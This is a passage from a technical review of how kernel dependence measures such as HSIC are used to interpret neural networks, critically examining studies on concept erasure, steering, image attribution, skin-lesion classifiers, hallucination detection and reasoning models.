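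The evidence is strongest for parts of speech, where removing the concept did far more damage than removing random directions. It is weak for grammatical relations, because removing any 738 of the 768 directions destroys almost all the information. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead of visible ones, its accuracy was 4.7% whether grammatical relations or random directions were removed.

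Elazar and colleagues knew that erasure might remove correlated properties, so they gave the correct labels back to the network and retrained its output layer. For most properties this restored the lost accuracy, which they took as evidence that the removed property accounted for the damage. That inference is unsafe because the correct labels can add new information. When words were hidden, supplying each one's correct tag from a set of 12 parts of speech raised accuracy to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. Labels can also compensate for the loss of a correlated property that they help predict. Wang and colleagues note the same two weaknesses in any directions that come from a linear probe, which can contain correlates of the concept and miss its nonlinear part.

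The intervention itself can also damage a model's output, which could be mistaken for evidence that the model depends on the concept. The autoencoder that Simai and colleagues use for erasure can also steer a network, meaning deliberately change its activations to alter its output, by decoding a code with a different concept label. They tried this with toxicity in the language model Qwen2.5-7B, replacing its final-layer activations at every word. The resulting text was unusable. Its perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the unmodified model, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. Decoding with the original label did similar damage, so the damage came from reconstruction error rather than the change of concept.

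They then kept the original activations and added only the difference between the decodings for "non-toxic" and "toxic". The average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074, and perplexity rose only to 3.8.

A change in a model's output does not show that the concept has been removed. In an experiment on gender in Llama-2-7B, adding a fixed vector to the activations made the model favour words of the target gender in 92.6% of cases. Yet new probes identified the original gender 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% before the change.

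### Steering one concept and moving others

Steering can reveal links between concepts that dependence scores don't detect. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. They could control how strongly two of these properties correlated, for example by adding more positive sentences about science. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for these sentences. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large set.

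By the usual correlational measures, the features separated the concepts well. Most features predicted only one concept. However, each concept was spread over several features, and probes typically needed about ten features to reach full accuracy.

Mueller and colleagues then took the feature that correlated best with each concept value, set it to five times its highest normal activation, and used probes on the last layer to measure the effect on all the concepts. They define selectivity as the effect on the target value divided by the sum of the effects on the values of all other concepts. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. If the target is a domain, the other concepts have seven values (two voices, two tenses and three sentiments), so a selectivity of 0.29 would mean that steering the feature affects each of them about half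 as much as the target, on average.

These side effects occurred because each feature influenced several concepts by itself. Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the features did not interfere with each other. Correlation in the autoencoder's training data does not explain the side effects either, since raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered average selectivity in only two of the six combinations of model and autoencoder.

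A feature can have a high η with one concept and a low η with all the others, yet steering it can still change several of those others. Part of the measured effect may come from the probes, which were not trained on activations five times above the normal maximum. Repeating the test with weaker steering, and scoring the sentences the model writes instead of its last layer, would show how much of the effect comes from the probes.

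## Attributing a network's output to input regions and concepts

Dependence measures can also help explain a network's output. They measure the dependence between the output Ŷ, such as a classifier's score for "cat", and either a part of the input, a concept, or a neuron. The evidence is strongest when the experimenter varies the input at random, because no confound can produce the dependence. When the variation comes from a dataset, the output can depend statistically on something the network never uses.

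### Hiding parts of an image at random

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, used HSIC to find the regions of an image that affect a classifier's output. Their method needs only the network's outputs, so it also works when the weights are secret:

1. Divide the image into a grid of 7 × 7 patches.
2. For each patch i, draw a random number Mᵢ that is 1 or 0 with equal probability. If it is 0, paint the patch black.
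3. Run the network on the masked image and record the output. Repeat this with 764 different masks, or with 1,536 for more accuracy.
4. For each patch, estimate the HSIC between Mᵢ and Ŷ, using an equality kernel on Mᵢ and a Gaussian kernel on Ŷ.

The method uses the same runs for all 49 patches. An earlier method based on Sobol indices, which measure shares of variance, needs about 51 times as many runs to reach an error of the same order.

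Because Mᵢ has only two equally likely values, the score reduces to

HSIC(Mᵢ, Ŷ) = ⅛ · MMD²(P(Ŷ | Mᵢ = 1), P(Ŷ | Mᵢ = 0)).

A patch therefore scores highly if the outputs are distributed differently when it is visible than when it is black, while the other patches vary at random. Because the visible patches are chosen at random, the patch itself must cause any such difference.

However, the effect is causal only for masked images. On average, half of each masked image is black, unlike most photographs used to train the network. A patch can matter little in the complete image because another patch shows the same thing, but matter a great deal when that other patch is often masked.

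To test the explanations, Novello and colleagues blacked out pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the class score fell (deletion). They also started from a baseline image and added the most important pixels first (insertion). The results for the network ResNet50 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs were:

| Method | Needs the network's internals? | Seconds per image | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
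|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC, 764 masks | No | 0.96 | 0.106 | 0.470 |
| HSIC, 1,536 masks | No | 1.67 | 0.105 | 0.481 |
| RISE | No | 8.43 | 0.114 | 0.554 |
| Sobol | No | 5.25 | 0.121 | 0.370 |
| Kernel SHAP | No | 4.10 | 0.185 | 0.480 |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | 1.02 | 0.138 | 0.386 |
| GradCAM++ | Yes | 0.13 | 0.124 | 0.497 |

On all four networks that Novello and colleagues tested, HSIC had the best deletion score of the methods that use only outputs, and RISE had the best insertion score. The researchers suggest that deletion favors sharply focused maps and insertion favors diffuse ones. If so, part of the difference comes from how focused the maps are and is weak evidence of which method identifies the right regions.

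HSIC was also used to explain the detections of YOLOv4, a network that locates objects in pictures. It took 34 seconds per image, compared with 155 for a version of RISE and 192 for Kernel SHAP, but it had the worst deletion score of the three. In one picture, YOLOv4 labelled a zebra as a cat, and the HSIC map highlighted a real cat in the corner that the other two methods' maps did not highlight.

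### Interactions between patches

A patch can have an HSIC of 0 and still affect a network's output. Suppose the output is high only if exactly one of two patches is visible. Showing the first patch then makes no difference on average, because it raises the output when the second is hidden and lowers it when the second is visible. Both patches score 0, although together they determine the output.

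Novello and colleagues measure such effects by subtraction:

HSIC(i × j) = HSIC((Mᵢ, Mⱼ), Ŷ) − HSIC(Mᵢ, Ŷ) − HSIC(Mⱼ, Ŷ).

The subtraction works only with a suitable kernel on the pair of patches. The method uses the product of (1 + k₀) for the two patches, where k₀ is ½ for equal mask values and −½ for different ones. In a simulation with two variables that did not interact, ordinary Gaussian kernels gave −0.004, although a squared distance cannot be negative. A suitable kernel gave a result close to 0.

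The raw numbers for patches and pairs are still on different scales. Let V be the kernel variance of the output. With these kernels, patch i alone explains the share

η(Ŷ | Mᵢ) = 2 · HSIC(Mᵢ, Ŷ) / V,

and the interaction of two patches explains a further 4 · HSIC(i × j) / V. If one adds the shares for all patches, pairs, triples and larger groups, the total is 1, because for a fixed image the masks determine the output.

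Suppose a network recognises a cat whenever at least one of its eyes is visible. Each eye explains a third of the variance in the output, and their interaction explains the remaining third. Yet the raw HSIC of the interaction is only half that of each eye.

In a photograph of a puma, Novello and colleagues found a value of 9.2 for the interaction between the left and right whiskers, and 8.2 for the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead. They concluded that the interaction was slightly more important, but as a share of variance it is more than twice as important. They chose this picture because it showed a strong interaction, and many images show none.

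The published values also can't be compared between images. With a Gaussian kernel on the output, a patch's HSIC can't exceed 0.25, but the maxima for four example images range from 8.2 to 40.6, so the values were rescaled in some unstated way. The bandwidth depends on each image's outputs too. Dividing by V would put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where a patch with no effect would average about 0.001 with 764 masks.

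### Testing concepts by betting

Masks can hide a region but not a concept such as "striped", which may have no location of its own. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) tests concepts without changing the image, using models such as CLIP that represent images and texts in the same space. The concept score Zⱼ is the similarity between the image's representation R and the representation of a word or phrase. Computing Zⱼ requires no labels, but it may be a poor measure of what people mean by that word or phrase.

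They define three null hypotheses, each of which says that concept j is unimportant in a different sense:

- **Global.** Ŷ and Zⱼ are independent across images.
- **Global conditional.** Ŷ and Zⱼ are independent given the scores of all other concepts on the list.
- **Local conditional.** Take one image and a few of its other concept scores. Among representations with those scores, fixing Zⱼ at this image's value as well does not change the distribution of Ŷ.

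A classifier's output can be statistically dependent on a concept even when the classifier's weights are perpendicular to the concept's direction. For example, if the classifier uses only the first coordinate of R and the concept is the second coordinate, the directions are perpendicular, but Ŷ and Zⱼ are dependent whenever the two coordinates are correlated.

Each test is a betting game that starts with a wealth of 1. In the global test, a round has four steps:

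1. Take two new images with outputs Ŷ₁ and Ŷ₂ and concept scores Z₁ and Z₂.
2. Swap the concept scores, which gives the artificial pairs (Ŷ₁, Z₂) and (Ŷ₂, Z₁).
3. From earlier images only, estimate a function w that is high for combinations of output and score that occur more often than independence would predict. It is the difference between the mean embeddings of the joint distribution and the independent one.
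4. Add up w for the two real pairs, subtract w for the two artificial ones, and squeeze the result into the range from −1 to 1. This is the payoff κ. Wealth is then multiplied by 1 + vκ, where v is the fraction staked.

If Ŷ and Zⱼ are independent, real and artificial pairs are equally likely, so the average payoff is 0 and the game is fair. In a fair game, the probability that wealth ever grows from 1 to 20 is at most 5%. The test can therefore reject independence as soon as wealth reaches 20, without the inflated error rate that repeatedly checking a p-value would cause.

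The test rejects sooner when dependence is strong. If the stake is always half of the wealth, wealth passes the rejection threshold of 20 after 32 rounds when every payoff is 0.2, and after 122 rounds when every payoff is 0.05. Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by this rejection time, although they note that it still lacks theoretical guarantees. Rejection times also depend on the kernel and the betting strategy.

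Testing many concepts raises the wealth needed to reject each null hypothesis. With 20 concepts, keeping the expected share of false discoveries below 5% requires a wealth of 400 for the first rejection, 200 for the second, and 20 for the twentieth.

The global conditional test replaces the swap with artificial concept scores drawn from the distribution of Zⱼ given the other concepts. The local test draws artificial representations that match the image's scores on the chosen concepts, once with Zⱼ also fixed and once without, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two. Both tests control error only if these distributions are correct, as is usual for tests of conditional independence. The list of concepts also matters, because if the other concepts were numerous enough to determine R, they would also determine Ŷ, and no concept could be important.

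In simulations with known distributions, the tests stayed within their specified error rates and rejected the null hypothesis sooner when the dependence was stronger. With a linear kernel, the global conditional test never detected dependence, however strong, because that kernel is not characteristic.

### What the betting tests found

Teneggi and Sulam trained a network to count coloured digits in artificial images. The number of red threes in an image depended on the numbers of orange threes and green fives, but not on blue twos or purple sevens. The global test correctly classed blue twos and purple sevens as unimportant for the predicted number of red threes. In the local test, green fives mattered only in images with orange threes. Grad-CAM, which highlights influential pixels, marked only the red threes. Teneggi and Sulam regard this as a shortcoming of pixel-based explanations.

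But a network that looked only at red threes and counted them perfectly would produce the same test results. Images with different numbers of green fives also contain different numbers of red threes, so a correct count of red threes varies with the number of green fives. The network was over 99% accurate, and Grad-CAM may well have been right. The tests measure how predictions vary with a concept in the data, which doesn't show that the network uses the concept.

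They then applied the tests to eight vision-language models. For ten animal species, they tested 20 concepts each, the ten most frequent attributes of the species and ten absent ones. The table compares the tests with a concept bottleneck, a linear classifier trained on the concept scores:

| Method | Agreement of rankings between models | F1 score for finding the attributes present |
|---|---|---|
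| Global test | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Global conditional test | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.53 |

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The F1 score was based on each method's top ten concepts, so a random ranking would score 0.50. Even the global test placed only about six or seven of the ten attributes in its top ten. However, an absent attribute can also be important, since a high score for "stripes" could count against a species without stripes.

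The local test did much better on photographs of birds, with an F1 score of 0.93 when it held one other concept fixed. For these photographs, Teneggi and Sulam used human annotations instead of concept scores and chose attributes especially typical of each species. When they used the models to score the concepts on another dataset, agreement between models fell from 0.81 to 0.59.

### Conditioning on the true label

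Comparing only images with the same true number of red threes removes the problem with the digit counter. A perfect counter gives the same answer for all of them, so its output no longer depends on green fives. Reimers, Runge and Denzler proposed a test of this kind in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (2020). Under their test, a feature X is relevant if X and the prediction Ŷ are dependent given the true label Y.

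The justification is Reichenbach's common cause principle, which says that if two variables are dependent, one causes the other or something else causes both. The prediction can't cause a feature of its own input, and the causal model assumes that the true label is the only common cause. So if the feature and the prediction are still dependent after conditioning on the label, the feature must affect the prediction.

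The effect size for this test is the kernel partial correlation ρ²(Ŷ, X | Y). In the earlier example of film reviews, suppose each network predicts whatever it stores, and X is whether the words are mostly positive. Network 1, which stores only the words, scores 1, and Network 2, which stores the opinion with random errors, scores 0.

The weak point is the assumption that the label is the only common cause. If exclamation marks go together with positive words in 80% of reviews, whatever the opinion, they help predict which words a review contains. Network 1's ρ² for exclamation marks is then 0.17, even though the network doesn't use them. The causal model excludes such cases by assuming that all other features are independent of X once the label is known, which is rarely true of features people can name.

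Reimers and colleagues first tried the test on a case where they knew the answer. A tiny network with a single six-pixel filter had to distinguish pictures of a box from pictures of a cross. Seven patterns occurred only in boxes, and each explained at least 97.8% of the variance in the output. When they conditioned on the label, only the pattern that matched the filter remained significant. The assumption was reasonable here because pictures of the same class differed only by independent noise in each pixel.

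One experiment tested a classifier that recognises 80 kinds of object in photographs of everyday scenes. Its score depended on the object's size for 73 kinds, on its vertical position for 51, and on its horizontal position for 10. The number for horizontal position may be low because training included randomly mirrored images. Objects lower in a photograph often look larger because they are closer to the camera, so part of the apparent effect of vertical position could be an effect of size.

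Finding no dependence is weak evidence of independence when the test uses few images. A network that told two species of sparrow apart showed no significant dependence on the yellow or white markings that ornithologists use, but the test had only 120 images. A classifier whose output never varied within a class would also show no dependence in any such test, even if it relied entirely on a shortcut that matched the labels perfectly.

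### Skin-lesion networks

Doctors distinguish melanoma from harmless moles by asymmetry, border, colour and the structures visible under magnification. In *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*, Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) examined whether networks rely on these features or on biases in the data. They tested nine networks that detect melanoma, six that detect seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth), and the eight outputs of an ensemble that distinguishes eight diagnoses.

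Because no single test suits all data, they combined three, all at the 1% level. One looks for a linear relationship, one checks whether a decision tree can predict one variable from the other, and one uses HSIC. They counted a feature as used if at least two tests agreed:

| Feature | Melanoma networks (of 9) | Keratosis networks (of 6) | Ensemble outputs (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
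| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Colour of the lesion | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Structures under magnification | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Patient's age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Patient's sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Coloured patches beside the lesion | 9 | 5 | 8 |

Four features with little or no diagnostic value, such as the lesion's orientation in the picture, served as controls. The majority vote flagged only 3 of the 92 combinations of network and feature.

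The HSIC test alone flagged 12 of the 92, although about one would be expected by chance. Some of these dependences may be real, since one of the controls, an image's number in the archive, partly indicates its source. But the test can also reject when X and Ŷ are independent within each diagnosis. It subtracts each label's averages from X and Ŷ, then measures the dependence between the remainders. If both variables vary more among melanomas than among other lesions, large remainders occur together, which the test can detect as dependence.

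For structures under magnification, the HSIC test was positive for 20 of the 23 outputs and the linear test for only 4. Reimers and colleagues conclude that lesions with many structures are harder to classify, but unequal spread could also explain the result.

The finding for asymmetry contradicts the 2020 study, which tested a melanoma and keratosis classifier of the same design. That study found symmetry relevant for keratosis (p = 0.022) but not for melanoma (p = 0.632). The later result is probably more reliable, because the later study used more images and measured symmetry differently. Still, the reversal shows how much a conclusion about whether a classifier uses a concept can depend on the details of the test.

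Coloured patches in images of skin lesions illustrate how a common cause can link a concept to a network's output. Every image with a patch shows a harmless lesion, so a network could learn to treat patches as a sign that a lesion is harmless. But most of these images come from a single study of moles in children. A network that ignored the patches but responded to children's skin or to that study's camera would also give different outputs for images with patches. Painting patches onto other images and observing the output would show whether the network responds to the patches themselves.

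Penzel, Reimers and colleagues acknowledge in *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence* that the method cannot show whether changing a feature would change the prediction. They interpret a positive result as information flowing from the feature to the prediction. They also replaced the flawed HSIC test with a conditional version that shuffles values only among images with the same label.

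In an artificial task where only 2 of 100 input features mattered, tests repeated throughout training flagged 26 features at the start and only the right two at the end. A melanoma experiment also repeated the tests throughout training, comparing a network trained from scratch with one that had first learned to classify ordinary photographs. Both came to depend on about 60% of the twelve features tested, including patient age and coloured patches. The network trained from scratch depended more on structures seen under magnification, and the other depended more on the lesion's border. The 60% figure counts significant results from tests on about 1,000 images at a time, so it does not measure how strongly the networks depend on any feature.

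### Separating useful from useless units

The methods so far examine a finished network. H-SPLID, which Miklautz, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *H-SPLID*, introduced, uses HSIC during training to make the output depend on only part of a layer. It divides the layer's coordinates into a salient part Zₛ, which the classifier uses, and a non-salient part Zₙ, which it can't access. Besides the usual classification loss, training minimises four quantities:

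- the spread of Zₛ within each class
- the overall spread of Zₙ
- HSIC(X, Zₛ), where X is the input, so that the salient part keeps little beyond what classification needs
- HSIC(Y, Zₙ), so that the non-salient part contains no information about the label.

A mask value βᵢ between 0 and 1 determines where coordinate i belongs. Miklautz and colleagues compute it from the coordinate's variance within and across classes, and their formula is equivalent to

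βᵢ = 1 / (1 + c · (1 − ηᵢ)),

where ηᵢ is the share of the coordinate's variance that the label explains (η with a linear kernel) and c is the ratio of the weights on the two spread terms. After training, coordinates above 0.5 count as salient. With c = 2, that means the label must explain more than half of the variance. With c = 1, any explained variance is enough, so the size of the salient part is partly a choice of the experimenter.

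To test the method, Miklautz and colleagues trained networks on images of two digits side by side, with only the left digit as the label. They then altered the right digit in the way most likely to mislead the network:

| Training | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy with the right digit altered |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.9% | 31.8% |
| H-SPLID | 97.1% | 87.5% |

The non-salient part predicted the left digit with 8.6% accuracy, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Altering the right digit is an intervention, so the drop to 31.8% shows that the standard network's output depended on that digit. Dependence in the data could not have shown this if the two digits varied independently.

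Miklautz and colleagues also prove that, for inputs from a truncated normal distribution, the number of salient coordinates and HSIC(X, Zₛ) together limit how much perturbations can change the predictions on average. Merely shrinking Zₛ can also lower HSIC(X, Zₛ), so a low value doesn't mean Zₛ contains little information.

Another approach, PCACE, ranks the neurons of an ordinary image classifier by the maximal correlation between their activations and the score for a class. The correlation lies between 0 and 1, but one detail shared by the activations and the score is enough to make it 1, so a neuron can rank first because of a few unusual images. A high rank also doesn't show that the neuron affects the output, though switching the neuron off would test this.

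### Comparing importances

None of these methods reports a number that means "the output depends on this feature alone" at 1 and "the output does not depend on it" at 0:

| Method | Number | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 | Where comparisons make sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC attribution | HSIC for each patch | The output is independent of whether the patch is visible | None | Between patches of one image |
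| Betting tests | Rejection time, as a share of the maximum | Almost immediate rejection | No rejection within the available data | Between concepts, with the same kernel and amount of data |
| Feature-use tests | Used or not used | No dependence detected | Dependence detected | Only roughly, since more data leads to more detections |
| H-SPLID | Mask value for each coordinate | The classifier can't use the coordinate | The classifier can use it fully | Within one trained network |
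| PCACE | Maximal correlation | The activation and the class score are independent | They share some non-constant function | Between neurons, with the risk that rare events dominate |

For patches, η(Ŷ | Mᵢ) has the desired endpoints, and for known features, ρ²(Ŷ, X | Y) has them within each true label. Comparing two networks also requires using the same images and the same kernel on the output for both.

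The share of output variance that a patch explains doesn't show how large the patch's effect is. A patch might explain 80% of the variance in an image where masking moves the class probability only between 0.98 and 0.99. In another image, a patch might explain 30% where the probability ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. The second patch has the larger effect, so the range of the output should be reported with the score.

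## Judging published scores from language models and world models

Four questions help in judging a published dependence score:

- **Are the kernels characteristic?** If they aren't, a score of 0 can hide some forms of dependence.
- **What does 1 mean?** HSIC has no fixed maximum, and CKA reaches 1 only under a condition much stricter than functional determination.
- **Which way does the dependence run?** HSIC and CKA are symmetric, so they can't show which variable determines the other.
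- **What is the baseline?** Shuffled data, an untrained network or something as simple as the length of a text may score just as high.

These questions apply when the score is computed from many pairs of observations, such as each input's representation and label. Two of the four recent studies below apply HSIC within a single text, where it is unclear what the pairs are.

### Detecting hallucinations with HIDE

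A language model hallucinates when its answer is false or unsupported by the text it was given. Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *HIDE and Seek*, suggest that the hidden states of a hallucinated answer are nearly independent of those of the prompt. Their method, HIDE, selects up to 20 keyword tokens from the prompt and the same number from the answer, takes their hidden states at a middle layer, and computes a score based on HSIC. A low score indicates a hallucination.

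The experiments covered six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B, where an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Answers generated | RACE | SQuAD | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
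|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIDE | 1 | 69.5% | 76.6% | 78.6% | 64.4% |
| Perplexity | 1 | 56.7% | 44.2% | 47.0% | 39.2% |
| Eigenscore | 5 | 55.5% | 68.4% | 66.4% | 80.0% |

Averaged across all models and datasets, HIDE's AUC was about 29% higher than that of the best other method that needs only one answer. Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that HIDE captures the loss of dependence behind hallucinations.

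This explanation is doubtful because of how HIDE estimates dependence. The bias-corrected HSIC needs at least four observations, and many answers have fewer than four tokens, so HIDE replaces n − 1, n − 2 and n − 3 in the formula with n. The modified score is always 0 for one token. For two tokens it is a quarter of the product of two Gaussian kernel values, which is always positive, so a two-token answer never scores as independent of its prompt.

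For longer answers, suppose that all kernel values are close to 1, as they are when the bandwidth is very wide. The three terms of the modified formula then add up to

score ≈ (n − 1)/n²,

where n is the number of selected tokens. The original correction would give 0 here, because its terms cancel. All six worked examples in the paper fit this formula:

| Selected tokens n | (n − 1)/n² | Published score |
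|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.249 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.187 |
| 6 | 0.139 | 0.139 |
| 14 (two examples) | 0.066 | 0.066 and 0.066 |
| 19 | 0.050 | 0.049 |

The kernel values seem to be close to 1, since the standard estimate of HSIC never exceeded 3 × 10⁻¹¹ on two of the datasets. So the score mostly reflects answer length, up to the limit of 20 tokens. The recommended threshold of 0.12 flags answers with exactly one selected token and those with eight or more. The correct answer "Greece" scored 0 because it had only one selected token. Dependence on length would also explain why the choice of layer made almost no difference.

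Length can still be a useful signal. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) used a language model to judge correctness and found that the length of a single answer detects hallucinations with an average AUC of 67% for a Llama model, against 75% for Eigenscore and 78% for perplexity. Matching answers against a short reference makes length even more predictive. If the reference is "Todd Bridges", a correct 14-word sentence fails both an exact match and the paper's alternative criterion, an overlap score (ROUGE-L) above 0.5. In the usual version of that score, an answer of L words that contains the two-word reference gets 4/(L + 2), so every such answer of six or more words counts as a hallucination.

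HIDE therefore needs to be compared with answer length as a baseline, a comparison that Chatterjee and colleagues don't report. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) includes length among its baselines. A stricter check would compare HIDE's scores only among answers with the same n. Detectors in general need such controls. *PARALLAX* (2026) evaluated 22 detectors and found that some with AUCs of 85% to 100% fell to near chance once artefacts were removed from the benchmarks. On one dataset, RAGTruth, none of the 22 was significantly better than chance.

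Even a correct estimator could not test the hypothesis with these data. HSIC measures dependence between paired variables, but HIDE selects keywords from the prompt and the answer separately, so there is no reason to pair the third keyword of one with the third keyword of the other. A proper test would pair each question's prompt representation with its answer representation, then compare the dependence among correct answers with that among wrong ones. It would need many questions, so it could not flag a single answer as wrong.

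### Information peaks during reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for the steps at which such a model's hidden state carries the most information about the correct answer. They ran six open models on 100 competition maths problems. At each generated token, they used HSIC with a Gaussian kernel as an estimate of the mutual information between the last layer's state and the state the same model produces when it reads the correct answer.

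A step counts as a peak if its value lies more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile. Peaks made up 0.5% to 4.8% of steps, depending on the model, and many fell on words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". Models without reasoning training had lower values and weaker peaks. Qian and colleagues conclude that the states at these words are especially informative and that the words are crucial for reasoning.

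True mutual information could not have peaks here. In theory, a left-to-right model's state at the end of a prompt determines the whole prompt, as explained in an earlier section. The problem in it determines the correct answer, so the mutual information reaches its maximum before the model writes its first word and stays there.

The same argument undermines the paper's theoretical link between peaks and accuracy. One of its theorems states that

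error probability ≤ ½ · (H(y) − I),

where H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y, and I is the mutual information between y and all the states together. Since I equals H(y), the error would have to be 0, yet real models make mistakes. The proof uses the error of the best possible reader of the states, which can be far lower than the model's own. The theorem also concerns true mutual information, and HSIC agrees with that only at 0.

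It is also unclear what the HSIC values measure. Each step provides only one pair, a state and an answer, but the published formula divides by (n − 1)², which is zero when n = 1. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026) reuses the implementation with 512 coordinates of the hidden state, which suggests that the coordinates serve as the observations. If so, the score measures how closely two vectors resemble each other coordinate by coordinate, not how states and answers vary across problems.

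The scores lack a baseline that uses the answer to a different problem. If "Wait" also produced a peak when compared with an unrelated answer, the peak would reflect something about the word rather than the answer. The reported averages also reach 4.04, but the published formula can't exceed 1 with a Gaussian kernel, so the calculation must differ from the description.

The number of peaks is weak evidence too, because the rule flags some steps even in random data. It flags 0.35% of values from a normal distribution and 4.8% from an exponential one, which is strongly skewed. The observed rates all lie between these two. A sequence of 512 independent, normally distributed values has an 83% chance of containing at least one peak, and a sequence of 50 has a 16% chance.

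The follow-up by Yauw and colleagues measured the share of problems with at least one peak. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the share was 87% to 97% in every domain. For a Qwen model with 7 billion, it was 63% in maths, 80% in code, 0% in logic and 2% in commonsense questions. The difference between the models may come from the settings. Yauw and colleagues limited Qwen to 512 tokens and Llama to 4,096. They also used a fixed bandwidth for Qwen but set Llama's separately for each problem, after warning that a badly chosen bandwidth destroys the signal.

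Qian and colleagues also carried out three interventions:

- **Banning words.** Preventing a model from generating the peak words lowered its accuracy on maths problems, while banning the same number of randomly chosen other words had little effect. However, the peak words include very common ones such as "The", "To" and "and", whereas most words in a model's vocabulary are rare. A fairer control would ban equally common words that don't occur at peaks.
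- **Repeating a layer.** When the model generated a peak word, they passed its state through one of the layers a second time. This raised a Llama model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition by 20% in relative terms. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is at most five.
- **Extending the reasoning.** Adding a word such as "So" or "Hmm" after the model had finished, and letting it continue, improved accuracy on two easier benchmarks. On AIME 2024, it helped only with budgets above about 6,000 tokens.

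The last two interventions show that extra computation can help, but they don't test whether the places chosen using HSIC were the right ones for it. Testing that would require repeating the interventions with words chosen another way.

### Visual tokens and the state of a simulated world

A world model predicts how a scene will change in response to actions, so a robot can plan by trying out actions in the model. *Sparse Imagination for Efficient Visual World Model Planning* (Chun, Jeong and Kim, 2025) uses a world model that represents each image as 196 vectors, called visual tokens, one per image patch. The method speeds up planning by dropping some of the tokens at random.

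To check how much information remained, they computed normalised HSIC between the tokens and the simulator's true state, which was the positions of 12,774 particles of loose material. They used a linear kernel on the tokens and a Gaussian kernel on the state, with 128 scenes at a time and 20 random selections of tokens. They describe a score of 0 as independence and 1 as maximal dependence. The score stayed high even after they dropped many tokens, so they concluded that little important information was lost.

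A linear kernel is not characteristic, so a score of 0 generally means only that the average token vector is the same for every state. This limitation matters little here. If the particles' positions determine the image, they also determine the tokens, so the average for a given state is the tokens themselves, and a score of 0 would mean that the tokens are the same in every state.

The score is 1 only if, after centring, the dot products between scenes' tokens are proportional to the Gaussian similarities between the scenes' states. When states vary continuously, the score can't reach 1 over the whole population of scenes, because the Gaussian kernel has infinitely many independent features and the tokens have finitely many. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean that the tokens contain 80% of the state.

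**The direction.** Planning requires the tokens to determine the state. In a simulator, the state determines the tokens anyway, and a symmetric score mixes the two directions. Suppose the state consists of 196 independent numbers of equal variance, and each token stores one of them. With linear kernels on both sides, the score after keeping a share s of the tokens is √s, while the share of the state's variance that the tokens explain is s:

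| Tokens dropped | Normalised HSIC | Share of the state explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.10 |

A slowly falling score is therefore compatible with a much larger loss of information.

The score uses the standard estimator, which is biased upward. If the tokens and the state each had an effective dimension of 30, the average score for 128 shuffled scenes would be 30/127, or about 0.24. The bias can also change with the number of tokens, so each drop rate needs its own shuffled baseline.

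Chun and colleagues also trained probes to predict the average position and the spread of the particles. Probes using a single random token predicted these about as well as probes using the encoder's summary token, although the results varied. This is more direct evidence that information about the state is distributed across the image, but it covers only four numbers describing the whole pile.

Their main evidence comes from planning itself:

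| Tokens used | Success, average of six tasks | Success, loose material | Seconds per planning step, average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69.8% | 75% | 183 |
| Random 50% | 69.7% | 60% | 109 |
| Random 10% | 46.7% | 40% | 74 |
| Summary token only | 50.7% | 20% | 71 |

Dropping half of the tokens left average success unchanged and cut planning time by 40%. On the loose-material task, which is the one with the HSIC scores, success fell by 15 percentage points, or only three of 20 trials. Selecting tokens at random did at least as well on average as more elaborate methods. With vision alone, the planner succeeded 58% of the time using random tokens and 22% using the tokens that received the most attention from the encoder. Chun and colleagues explain that a fixed selection can miss a region that becomes important only when an object moves there.

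### Known and unknown concepts in Steerling-8B

In the studies so far, researchers measured dependence in a trained network. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, instead reduce dependence during training. Their language model, Steerling-8B, splits each hidden state into three parts before predicting words:

h = k̂ + û + ε.

The known part k̂ is a weighted sum of vectors for labelled concepts from a library of over 33,000. The unknown part û is a weighted sum of vectors for concepts that the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. Because the model's output layer is linear, each word's logit (its score before conversion to probabilities) is exactly the sum of the contributions from k̂, û and ε.

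To keep the unknown part from duplicating the known one, training includes a penalty inspired by HSIC with a linear kernel. For m tokens and vectors with d coordinates, it is equal to

((m − 1)/d²) · Σᵢⱼ Cov(ûᵢ, k̂ⱼ)².

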